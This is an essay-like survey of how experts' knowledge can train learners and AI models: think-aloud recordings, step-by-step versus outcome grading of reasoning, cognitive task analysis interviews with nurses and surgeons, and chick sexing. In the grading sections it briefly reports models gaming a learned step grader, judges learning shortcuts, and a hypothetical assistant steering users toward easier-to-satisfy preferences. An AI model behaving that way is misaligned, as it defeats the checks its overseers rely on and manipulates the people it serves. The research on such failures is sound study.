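A developer might have a language model write the transcripts instead. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tried this with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with a computer tutor. They gave the model what a student had just said and had it generate the student's next remark.

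The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through most of the problem. More information about the problem made its remarks even more coherent but only slightly more like the students'. The model also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36 per cent of the steps right, but its average estimate of their chance of success was 69 per cent, and 83 per cent when it had more information. It overestimated them by less when asked for a plain yes or no.

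Experts speak more coherently than beginners, so a model might imitate a radiologist more convincingly than it imitates a beginner, and newer models or training on real recordings might improve the imitation further. But when a radiologist says "rib end? No, too high", the remark is useful to a trainee because the radiologist really did consider the rib. A model that knows the verdict could invent a hesitation at any point, and the trainee would then learn to worry about the wrong things.

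### Training a learner on the recordings

None of these experiments trained a learner on experts' recordings and compared it with one trained on their verdicts. Xie and colleagues' programs come closest, but they modelled ordinary people's tastes.

Recordings might avoid one problem with written rationales. In the dementia study by Su and colleagues, models did badly when they had to explain before predicting, possibly because whoever wrote their training rationales already knew which patients had become ill. A radiologist who thinks aloud hasn't yet reached a verdict and doesn't know the result of the scan. A model trained to produce her transcript and then her verdict would learn from someone working without the answer, as the model will have to do with a new film. The transcript would also include possibilities she raised and then rejected, which a rationale written to support a known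 answer rarely includes.

Recording may also add little time. Talking added about 6 per cent to the time that players spent on the Game of 24, far less than highlighting added for the annotators of film reviews. If reading X-rays aloud is similar, the radiologist could record herself labelling 16 X-rays in the time she needs to label 17 in silence, so the 16 transcripts together would only have to improve the model more than one extra label would. A fair trial would train one model on 17 labels for every 16 labels with transcripts given to the other, and test both on X-rays where the patch appears without the white square.

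## Grading each step of a solution

An expert can also teach by marking each step of a trainee's or model's written solution right or wrong, without putting her own thinking into words. Most research on this method, called process supervision, has used mathematics, where researchers can check the results against known answers.

A short sum shows how it differs from outcome supervision. A stallholder has six apples. Four are bad, and she sells the rest for £2 each, then spends £1 on tea. How much money does she have left? A model writes:

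1. 6 − 4 = 2, so she has two apples to sell.
2. Add the price to the number of apples: 2 + 2 = 4, so she takes £4.
3. 4 − 1 = 3, so she has £3 left.

An outcome grader compares £3 with the answer key and marks the solution right. A step grader marks step 2 wrong, because the model added when it should have multiplied. The final answer is still right only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. With seven apples, the same method gives £4 instead of £5.

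### What the marks contain

An expert who grades each step gives many small verdicts on someone else's work. If she stops at the first mistake in a ten-step solution, her marking has eleven possible results, because the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or there can be none. A single verdict on the whole solution has only two. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Her marks carry at most 3.5 bits, and the single verdict carries at most one. On hard problems the verdict usually carries much less. If 95 per cent of a model's solutions are wrong, a verdict of "wrong" carries about 0.07 bits.

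A step grader's marks don't record how she would have solved the problem herself. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a learner who sees a master's false starts and abandoned approaches, none of which appear in step marks. The grader may have a reason for each mark, but training normally discards it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn from feedback in words, notes that process supervision reduces her judgement of each step to a score and omits what she said. If the radiologist marks "density at right apex is the first rib" wrong, the trainee doesn't learn that the patch sits too high to be rib.

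But her marks do fall on the learner's own mistakes, which a rationale for the same film might never mention.

### Two founding comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on primary-school word problems. The researchers trained one version of a language model on final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they trained it further on those that ended in the right answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions that people had written. For each version, the researchers then had people check the steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

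| Training, and how the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only; most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions; most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating written solutions; outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions; step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the paper's best-known result, shown in the first two rows, the final answers were about equally good, but the model trained on answers alone more often reached them by faulty steps. In one solution it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. However, nobody graded steps to train either model. The second learned from complete written solutions, which are closer to rationales.

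The effect of step grades appears in the last two rows, where a reward model chose among 96 solutions, and it is small. The step-trained grader learned from 9,856 marks on 1,560 solutions. It started as a copy of the outcome-trained grader, so the comparison measures what a modest number of marks added to many outcome labels.

The outcome-trained grader did well partly because it had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with people's step marks 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

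About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step marks in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used harder problems, a stronger model and far more marks, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Their grader estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. If it gave the three steps of the apple sum 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution would score 0.09. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was right 78.2 per cent of the time. They also tried 234 questions from recent examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each. The step-trained grader chose a right answer for 72.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome-trained grader and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

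The outcome-trained grader had learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the step-trained grader had learned from solutions that people had marked, most of them wrong but convincing. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained grader in place of the human markers and trained smaller graders on identical sets of solutions. They tried two kinds of outcome label. One came from an answer key, which would mark the apple sum right. For the other, the large grader gave a single verdict on the whole solution, so it would mark the sum wrong because of step 2 without showing where the mistake was.

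Step marks gave the best results with every amount of data, and whole-solution verdicts clearly beat the answer key. So part of step marks' advantage over an answer key comes from reading the reasoning, and the rest from saying where it fails. Lightman and colleagues consider whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline but invite readers to decide for themselves. That baseline is better for deciding what to ask of an expert, because the same judge supplied both the verdicts and the marks. That judge was a model, though, so its judgements were not affected by fatigue or changing standards.

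They also argue that, when there is no answer key, marking the steps should take an expert about as long as giving a verdict on the whole solution, since she has to look for the first mistake before she can call the solution correct. Written rationales, by contrast, always take extra time.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. In their data, too, a few step marks do about as well as many outcome labels, but step marks do better when there are more of them. By choosing convincing solutions with wrong answers for marking, they got the same improvement from about 2.6 times fewer solutions, though they needed the answer key to know which solutions were wrong.

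### Whether outcomes are enough in theory

Totals can reveal the value of their parts. A shopper whose receipts show only the total can work out the price of each item, if she has enough receipts and the items appear in different combinations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind for solutions made up of steps. The learner sees n solutions and the total value of each, and finds the step values that best fit those totals. It then uses them to predict how well some new way of solving problems would do. Leaving out constants and a term for the number of possible explanations, its error is at most

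H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps and C measures coverage. If C stays the same, a problem with twice as many steps needs at most about eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee. Mathematicians call such growth polynomial, and by that standard outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision.

Coverage describes how well the training solutions represent the choices that the new method would make. It is measured by C, which compares how often the new method reaches each situation and makes each choice there with how often the training solutions do, and takes the largest ratio. Suppose a problem has ten steps with two options at each, the training solutions choose by coin toss, and the new method always takes the better option. If each step presents the same situation whatever came before, half of the training solutions make the better choice there, and C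 is 2. But if the situation includes everything written so far, as it does for a language model, only one training solution in 1,024 makes the same ten choices as the new method, so C is 1,024 and doubles with every further step.

The results that favour step grading concern cases where coverage is poor. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a tree of choices in which the learner starts by picking at random. With four options at each of ten steps and only one correct path, the learner needs about a million attempts on average to find it, and until then an outcome grader gives every attempt the same mark. If a step grader shows how far each attempt stayed on the path, the learner can settle one step at a time and needs about 40 attempts.

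Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, shows that outcomes give less information about early steps as a solution gets longer. Suppose an answer is right only if every step is, and each later step has a 90 per cent chance of being right. A sound start then leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time if one step follows, but only 12 per cent of the time if twenty do, which is hard to distinguish from the zero per cent that follows a bad start. Emadi's model assumes that each stage loses at least a fixed proportion of the signal that distinguishes good work from bad. In his example of a computer-chip factory, each stage keeps 85 per cent of the signal, and 10,000 tested wafers are enough to judge stages up to about 47 steps before the end. Doubling the number of wafers extends this by only about four steps. An inspection partway through restarts the count, so an expert might not have to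 mark every step. Evenly spaced inspections are best if all stages lose the same proportion of the signal.

Emadi points out that his result doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because in his setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) finds a smaller gap, which grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, provided the steps are not redundant. A gap of that size is compatible with the theorem even when coverage is good. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to learners that choose what to try next. It also shows how much depends on the theorem's conditions, by constructing a two-step problem in which outcome supervision needs exponentially more attempts as the number of features behind the rewards grows. Outcomes can therefore be uninformative even when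 solutions are short.

The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the step values. If the total depends only on whether the final answer is right, it includes no penalty for an unsound step such as adding apples to pounds. The theorem then guarantees that the learner gets right answers, but not that its steps are sound.

### Why outcome rewards worked in practice

Developers could start with a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, rather than one that guessed at random. Such a model may take the right step 80 per cent of the time, in which case it completes a ten-step solution correctly about once in nine attempts. Developers can then use an answer key to identify the correct attempts.

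Strong reasoning models have mostly learned from rewards based on automatic answer checks. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) calls these rewards a core driver of progress in such models, and cites DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Training usually compares several solutions to the same problem, as it does with a judge's verdicts, and gives every word of a right solution the same credit, including any wrong steps. Models trained on steps that didn't match their mazes could still solve mazes, so a model may not need valid steps to reach right answers.

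As theory suggests, the method fails when all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, because the answer check then gives no reason to prefer one attempt to another. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in about two cases out of three. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of the problems in one collection and 82.9 per cent in a harder one. A round of training lowered these figures only to 39.9 and 78.2 per cent.

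If developers reward every step instead, a model can exploit the mistakes of a learned step grader. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on step scores combined into one reward, the scores kept rising while the number of right answers stayed flat. Their own method, VeriGate, uses the answer check when some attempts succeed and others fail. It uses the step grader only when all attempts fail, which helps the model learn from problems it can't yet solve. VeriGate raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20 per cent for the small model and 12 per cent for a larger one.

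### Step marks from outcome labels

Developers can also produce step marks without an expert. They commonly have a model finish a partial solution many times, then mark the latest step by how often the final answer is right. This measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. In the apple sum, most continuations from the wrong step "so she takes £4" would still reach the right answer, £3, so that step would get a good mark.

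*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a better method. A judge model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks every step, and then says whether the answer is right. It earns 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 if not, regardless of its step marks. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels still improved the step marks. On a test of finding the first wrong step, where 100 is perfect, a model with four billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A published grader trained on the human marks from Lightman and colleagues' study scored 56.5, though it was built on an older model.

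The written thinking was essential. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model give its marks without thinking first, training improved them by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with thinking. A judge that checks the steps before deciding is more often right about the answer, so rewarding right verdicts also rewards careful checking. The researchers express this as a lower limit, in bits, on what the judge's thinking must contain about the steps:

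information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

A is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge starts thinking. B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's rate of wrong verdicts, and C (unrelated to coverage) is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if we knew which steps were right. A shortcut that immediately reveals the outcome makes A small, so the judge doesn't need to check anything. In mathematics C is usually small, because sound steps lead to right answers and unsound steps rarely do.

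Two of their results show the limits of the method. One older model kept getting better at predicting whether an answer was right, but its step marks improved at first and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut, much as judges rewarded only for choosing the better response gradually gave vaguer reasons. The gains were also much smaller on tasks where a model searches for information or uses software. On these, the three trained models found the first error only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more often than before training. Like the trainee who overlooks a patch, models often fail these tasks by omission. They leave out an action or gather too little evidence, so no written step is clearly wrong.

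Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also used no outcome labels. They took the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, considered many solutions together, and trained a grader to find the most plausible positions for the first mistakes. The grader located these mistakes up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The model's probabilities evidently already contained a good deal of information about valid mathematics. This is useful to a developer who wants a step grader, but the training didn't pass any expert's judgement to the learner.

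### When a step is itself a matter of judgement

All these methods work better when the soundness of the steps is closely linked to whether the answer is right, and that link is weaker when a verdict has only two possible values. Suppose half of all solutions are sound and always end correctly. If unsound solutions to sums reach the right answer 5 per cent of the time, one right answer in 21 rests on unsound steps. A trainee who reads a film badly must still write "scan" or "no scan", and may be right half the time by luck. In that case, one right verdict in three would rest on an unsound reading.

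Suppose, with these invented figures, that the judge has no information about the outcome before it starts thinking. The lower limit guaranteed by Fan and colleagues is then above zero for the sums if the judge gets fewer than about 28 per cent of outcomes wrong, but for the films only if it gets fewer than about 6 per cent wrong. A judge that identified every sound reading correctly would still get about 25 per cent of the verdicts wrong, because it couldn't tell which of the unsound readings had been lucky. It could do better only by learning something other than the soundness of the steps.

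Grading an X-ray reading against a later CT scan would mark a careful reading wrong for missing what the X-ray couldn't show. Grading by outcome can also reward the wrong behaviour. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to satisfy its users, which might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere.

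Step marks therefore seem more necessary in medicine and law than in mathematics, but experts in those fields will find it harder to agree on them. Tayal and colleagues note that process supervision is difficult to define where the correctness of an intermediate step is ambiguous. Raters disagreed even about primary-school sums. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers alone, and two raters checked the solutions that reached the right answer. Both raters found a mistake in 7.9 per cent of these solutions and at least one did in 31.7 per cent, so they disagreed about nearly a quarter. If two radiologists agree on each step of a ten-step reading 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all ten steps only 35 per cent of the time.

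Some steps in such work don't need an expert. A lawyer's assistant can check that clause 9 limits the supplier's liability to the fees paid, but the lawyer should judge whether the client should accept that limit and whether the assistant has overlooked a more important clause. A developer could ask the lawyer to handle only those questions and, when the stakes justify it, have a second lawyer mark the same steps. If the two lawyers disagree, their marks at least show which step they disagree on, while opposite verdicts on the whole contract would not. If each lawyer also explained her mark at that step in a sentence, the explanation would preserve the part of her judgement that the mark leaves out.

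A developer who hopes to avoid needing these marks by training on outcomes can test the resulting judge on readings where the verdict doesn't show which steps are right. The radiologist would need to mark only a few dozen, including some that recommend a scan for the wrong reason and some that describe the film correctly but then apply the wrong rule. A judge that has learned to check steps should find the mistake in both kinds, while one that has learned only to predict verdicts will tend to pass every step of a reading that ends in the right recommendation.

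## Interviewing experts about how they work

An interviewer can ask an expert about any part of her work, whereas an expert marking a trainee's steps responds only to what the trainee wrote. Researchers developed these interviews, which are part of cognitive task analysis, because experts' own rules and lessons left out much of how they work.

### Rules that could diagnose but not teach

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, using if/then rules supplied by experts. It did well in several formal evaluations, so researchers at Stanford built a second program, GUIDON, to teach the same rules to medical students. Clancey (1981) explains why the rules made poor teaching material in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*.

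One MYCIN rule applies to patients with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, who are taking steroids and for whom doctors have only circumstantial evidence of the cause. The rule points to the bacterium E. coli with a strength of 0.4, and to two others with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. That is enough for a diagnosis, but it doesn't explain to a student what steroids have to do with E. coli. Steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. A student who knows this can guess that other drugs with the same effect should raise the same suspicion. MYCIN could apply the rule without this reason, which nobody had recorded. When a user asked why the program needed a fact, it could only show which rule it was trying to apply.

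The rules also obscured the experts' strategy. The steroids rule checks for meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial, but MYCIN had no record of why the rule's author chose that order. MYCIN also tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student who copied its questions couldn't have told which parts of the order were deliberate and which were arbitrary. Clancey adds that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because she can think about what justifies it.

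### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Experts leave things out when they teach in person, too. Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70 per cent of the decisions they make in a complex task. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* that clinical teachers recall only about 30 per cent of their automated decisions. Two small studies of surgeons show what such figures count.

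In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery, in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The four who worked from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The single interview produced a more complete and accurate description than the other surgeons gave.

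In the second study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching how to make an emergency opening in a patient's neck to let them breathe. They compared the transcripts with a list of 46 steps drawn up with the help of interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 3.6 of the five decision steps (73 per cent), 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 14 of the 27 actions, and they explained how to perform only 3.6 of the 27 actions.

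The 73 per cent therefore represents about 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities, five decisions for each of three surgeons. Because the researchers worked from transcripts, they probably counted a step as omitted if the teacher demonstrated it without mentioning it. They probably also counted steps on the list that the surgeon doesn't take. Both studies make it very likely that experts leave out a lot when they teach a procedure, but they aren't evidence that a radiologist explaining a film or a lawyer explaining a contract would leave out 70 per cent.

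When interviewed, the three teachers described an average of 20 of the 46 steps without prompts and 31 with prompts, which still left out about a third of them.

### Deciding by recognition

In the critical decision method, interviewers ask experts about a real event to try to recover what they leave out. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the method during a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a short history by Klein on his website.

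According to many theories of good decision-making, people should set criteria, list several options and score each one. Militello (2026) writes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that this approach quickly becomes unworkable when there is no time to gather information, and that there is little evidence of people using it even when they have time. Klein proposed that experienced people usually decide by recognition. A fire commander, for example, sees a fire as one of a familiar kind, so he knows what to watch, what to expect and what usually works. In the simplest case, he does what usually works. If the situation puzzles him, he imagines what events could have led to it. If he doubts his plan, he imagines carrying it out, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem. He considers one plan at a time and takes the first that seems workable.

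Suppose a fire commander thinks he is facing an ordinary kitchen fire and sends in a crew with a hose. He expects the flames to die down within a minute or so. When they don't, he suspects that the fire is somewhere else and pulls the crew out. If someone asked him only why he pulled them out, he might never mention that expectation, even though it shows what kind of fire he thought it was.

If Klein is right, it is better to ask a fire commander what he noticed and expected than to ask why he preferred one plan to another, because the second question invites him to make up a comparison. But Klein's account comes largely from interviews like these, so it can't be independent proof that they are accurate. De Groot's finding that chess masters think of better moves, but not more of them, independently supports Klein's account.

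An interviewer should also avoid ordinary cases. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that most trained people can handle routine problems, and that expertise often shows only in rare ones that textbooks don't cover.

### Nurses and a disease of the bowel

Necrotising enterocolitis is a disease of premature babies in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Nurses need to spot it early, but the first signs, such as a slightly swollen belly, are likely to appear at some point in any premature baby's stay. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the critical decision method to find out how nurses recognise the disease early. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five with one to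 three years in neonatal intensive care. Each interview took one and a half to two hours.

1. **Choosing an incident.** The interviewer asked the nurse for a case in which she had suspected the disease and been right.
2. **Building the timeline.** They put the events in order and marked each point at which the nurse's view of the baby had changed. An incident had 3.8 such points on average, and one had 11.
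3. **Probing.** They went back over the timeline, and the interviewer asked what the nurse had thought, suspected and judged at each point.
4. **Looking for contrasts.** The nurse then described a case in which she had wrongly suspected the disease, and one in which she had missed it or taken it for something else. Interviewers often also ask what a beginner would have missed. Militello could compare the experts with less experienced nurses directly.

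The answers below are invented, but the signs in them come from the study.

| Question | Possible answer | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice when you came on shift? | "His belly was bigger, and there was milk left in his stomach from the last feed." | Seeing |
| How was he different from the day before? | "He used to kick when I changed him. Now he just lay there." | Seeing |
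| What did you think was wrong? | "Maybe just an immature gut. Maybe the start of something." | Concluding |
| If it was the disease, what did you expect next? | "Pauses in his breathing. Bad colour." | Both |
| Why did you call the doctor then? | "He had belly signs and he looked infected. I wanted his feeds stopped." | Concluding |
| What would a new nurse have missed? | "That he'd gone quiet. She'd have thought he was sleeping well." | Seeing |

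The question about expectations belongs to both kinds because the nurse's answer both follows from what she thinks is wrong and determines where she will look next. The second question matters because nurses seldom go by a single sign. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, which brings together several such studies, found that they attend to patterns of subtle signs over time and constantly compare a patient's present state with an earlier one. A written rationale for the call to the doctor would probably mention the swollen belly and the breathing, but it might well leave out how the baby had kicked the day before.

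Militello sorted the signs into three groups. Early signs in the gut include a growing belly, undigested milk and traces of blood in the stool. Signs of infection include changes in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing, and the "look of the baby". Late signs include a hard or discoloured belly and visible blood. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early signs becomes suspicious and looks for more, and for signs of infection. If she finds two or more early signs along with signs of infection, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign means the baby needs help at once.

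The nursing textbooks that Militello consulted often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones, and contained little about signs outside the belly. The nurses' version puts the signs in order and shows the reader what to look for next. MYCIN's rules had hidden this kind of strategy. The nurses' version also helps a new nurse organize what she sees on the ward. But an entry such as "look of the baby" indicates that experienced nurses see something in a sick baby without describing it.

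Interviews can sometimes reveal unwritten cues that experts use. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) describes earlier interviews by Crandall and colleagues about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborn babies. Thirty-six per cent of the cues that nurses had used to recognise it early appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone and "sick eyes", and later appeared in nursing textbooks.

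### How far to trust the answers

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the expert nurses and the less experienced ones. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies. She could easily have missed a difference with only five nurses in the less experienced group, but the framework may describe what any competent nurse knows rather than what an expert adds.

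Nurses had worried about most of the babies in the interviews, so the interviews show which signs nurses remember from worrying cases, but are much weaker evidence of how often the same signs appear in babies who stay well. Breathing pauses or a slow heartbeat came up at 35 per cent of the timeline points where nurses were at the second of four levels of concern, and at 58 per cent of those at the third level. A nurse cannot work out from either figure how likely a baby with breathing pauses is to have the disease. In the dementia study by Su and colleagues, rationales written about known cases misled models for much the same reason. Militello also asked for cases of false alarm, which helps, and applying her three rules to the charts of a few hundred babies could help more.

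The answers also depend on memory. Militello's 2026 account cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after a first interview. This consistency is reassuring, but people can repeat the same mistake. If a nurse says that a baby's breathing pauses became more frequent before she called the doctor, someone can check that against the chart, but not whether the pauses were why she called.

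Analysing the interviews also takes judgement. Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 timeline points. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.81 on which cues the nurse had mentioned, but only 0.50 on what she had done.

### What learners gained

Trainers have used such interviews to write courses, and several trials have compared the results with other teaching. A meta-analysis from 2013 combined the available trials across different fields, and Zehnder and colleagues cite its average effect, a Hedges's g of 0.871. This measure expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

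g = c × (mean score of one group − mean score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within the groups. The factor c corrects for small samples and is slightly below 1, for example 0.96 for two groups of 11. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.871 means the average learner taught from interviews did better than about 81 per cent of those taught in other ways. But the meta-analysis included relatively few studies, and their effects varied substantially with the type of interview and the setting, so the average effect is a poor predictor of any one course's results.

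Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants in all and found even larger effects. In the studies that reported suitable scores, people given interview-based training scored higher than those trained conventionally, by 1.36 standard deviations for knowledge of a procedure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 for surgical trainees' technical performance (1.17 to 2.96). If accurate, the second figure puts the average trainee given interview-based training above 98 per cent of the comparison group. Each figure comes from only four small trials, and the reviewers had some concern about bias, partly because they could not see the studies' original plans. Only seven of the 12 studies reported how they had obtained the experts' knowledge.

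Two studies that tested only medical students found no improvement in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues think students may need some experience of surgery before they can use the more difficult points. That makes sense if much of the advice refers to things a student has never seen or felt.

Students can still learn the steps and decisions. Bhattacharyya, Sugand and colleagues (2018), in *Trauma simulation training*, taught 22 medical students how surgeons repair a broken thigh bone by putting a metal rod inside it. Eleven received the standard manual for the operation. The other 11 received a web page based on interviews with three surgeons, which set out the steps, decisions, likely errors and remedies alongside video clips with a spoken commentary. The two groups had scored about the same beforehand. Both had a week with their material and spent just under an hour on it on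 average. In a test on a phone app, the web page group's median scores for the four parts of the operation then ranged from 77 to 82 per cent, and the manual group's from 58 to 67 per cent.

The web page differed from the manual in its videos and commentary as well as its content, so the trial can't show how much the interviews contributed. One of the surgeons recorded the commentary by describing the video as he watched, without prompts, rather than in an interview, and the other two reviewed it. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, make a similar criticism of earlier research in general, which didn't separate the effect of the content's source from the effect of the lessons' design.

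In all this research, the comparison groups learned from manuals, ordinary courses or experts who explained things without prompting. Such teaching already contains many reasons and instructions. The trials suggest that interviews improve on the explanations experts give unaided, but don't show whether interviews teach more than verdict labels. To test this, a hospital could give one group of new nurses babies' charts, each marked with an expert's verdict. A second group would get Militello's framework and fewer charts, so that both groups used the same amount of expert time. Both would then judge new charts, including some of healthy babies with swollen bellies.

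Interviews have also shaped training with simulated patients. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, interviewed beginners and experts about how they recognise sepsis in children. The experts talked more than the beginners about testing possible explanations and about events that had gone against their expectations. According to Militello's 2026 account, the resulting training improved the recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes. Simulations give trainees practice at noticing signs as well as advice about them, so some of the benefit may come from the practice.

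### What an interview costs

Militello's 19 interviews took between 28 and 38 hours of nurses' time, not counting transcription and coding. If a nurse could judge a baby's chart in five minutes, 38 hours would produce 456 verdicts, about as many cases as the soybean program needed. But at most 7.7 per cent of babies in neonatal intensive care get the bowel disease, and perhaps only 1 per cent, so 456 randomly chosen charts would include about five to 35 babies who had it. An interviewer can ask directly about the rare cases, and about habits that apply to every future baby. However, a developer could also select charts of babies known to have had the disease, which would make labels much more competitive with interviews.

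The interviewer also needs skill, because she has to recognise a useful incident, keep the story in order and think of the right question while taking notes. To make this easier, Militello and Robert Hutton developed a set of simpler interviews. In one, which takes 20 minutes or less, the expert breaks a task into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. In another, the interviewer supplies the incident and asks the expert about each major event in it. If several radiologists discussed the film of the man with the cough in this way, their answers would be easier to compare than memories of different patients. In a study of these methods, psychology students interviewed firefighters and naval technicians after a six-hour workshop, and the material they collected was found to be relevant and accurate. This result is encouraging for the interviews, but it doesn't show that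 anyone learned more from the material.

It can be hard to find the right experts to interview. Klein and MacGregor note that the best people may be too busy or may dislike talking about their work, and that an organisation may judge expertise by rank. They also warn that experts may be unwilling to disagree with one another in public.

This last problem affects how researchers combine several interviews. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked their three surgeons to review one another's steps, first separately and then face to face, and kept only the steps that all three accepted. If each surgeon independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a step, it would survive only about half the time. Requiring unanimity removes personal quirks, but it can also remove the most valuable items. If only one nurse in three can recognise "sick eyes", the other two may well vote against including it.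 Researchers could instead keep every item, record who proposed it and who objected, and use a later test to decide which to drop.

A developer could give Militello's three rules to a language model as instructions, without any training. MYCIN's history suggests including the reasons behind the rules and the order in which to check things, so that the model has some guidance when a baby doesn't fit the rules. The developer could then compare this model with one trained on verdicts that took the same number of hours to collect.

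The interviews could also supply part of the test. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) turned interviews about sepsis into realistic scenarios for nursing students, and a developer could do the same for a model. The most useful scenarios would probably come from the false alarms and missed cases that Militello asked for. A learner that only matches signs to verdicts is likely to fail on both, because the familiar signs appear without the disease in a false alarm, while the early signs of a missed case are absent or easy to explain away.

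## Teaching what to look at: gaze records, described appearances and sorted examples

A new nurse who reads that a seriously ill baby may have "sick eyes" still has to learn what sick eyes look like. Teachers have tried telling learners where to look and what shape to find there, giving them many examples sorted by verdict, and playing back an expert's eye movements. Developers have tried similar methods on models.

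### One minute of instruction about chicks

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching to avoid spending money on feeding males. Professional chick sexers look at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent for about half a second, and sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

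In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) described much of the skill on one sheet of paper. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs. From those areas, the researchers worked out that the bump bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

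Their sheet told readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or just above them. A bump round like a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and one that was flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. Reading this took about a minute. Students and staff at two universities judged the 18 photographs twice, without learning which answers were right. Only those at one university read the sheet between the two rounds.

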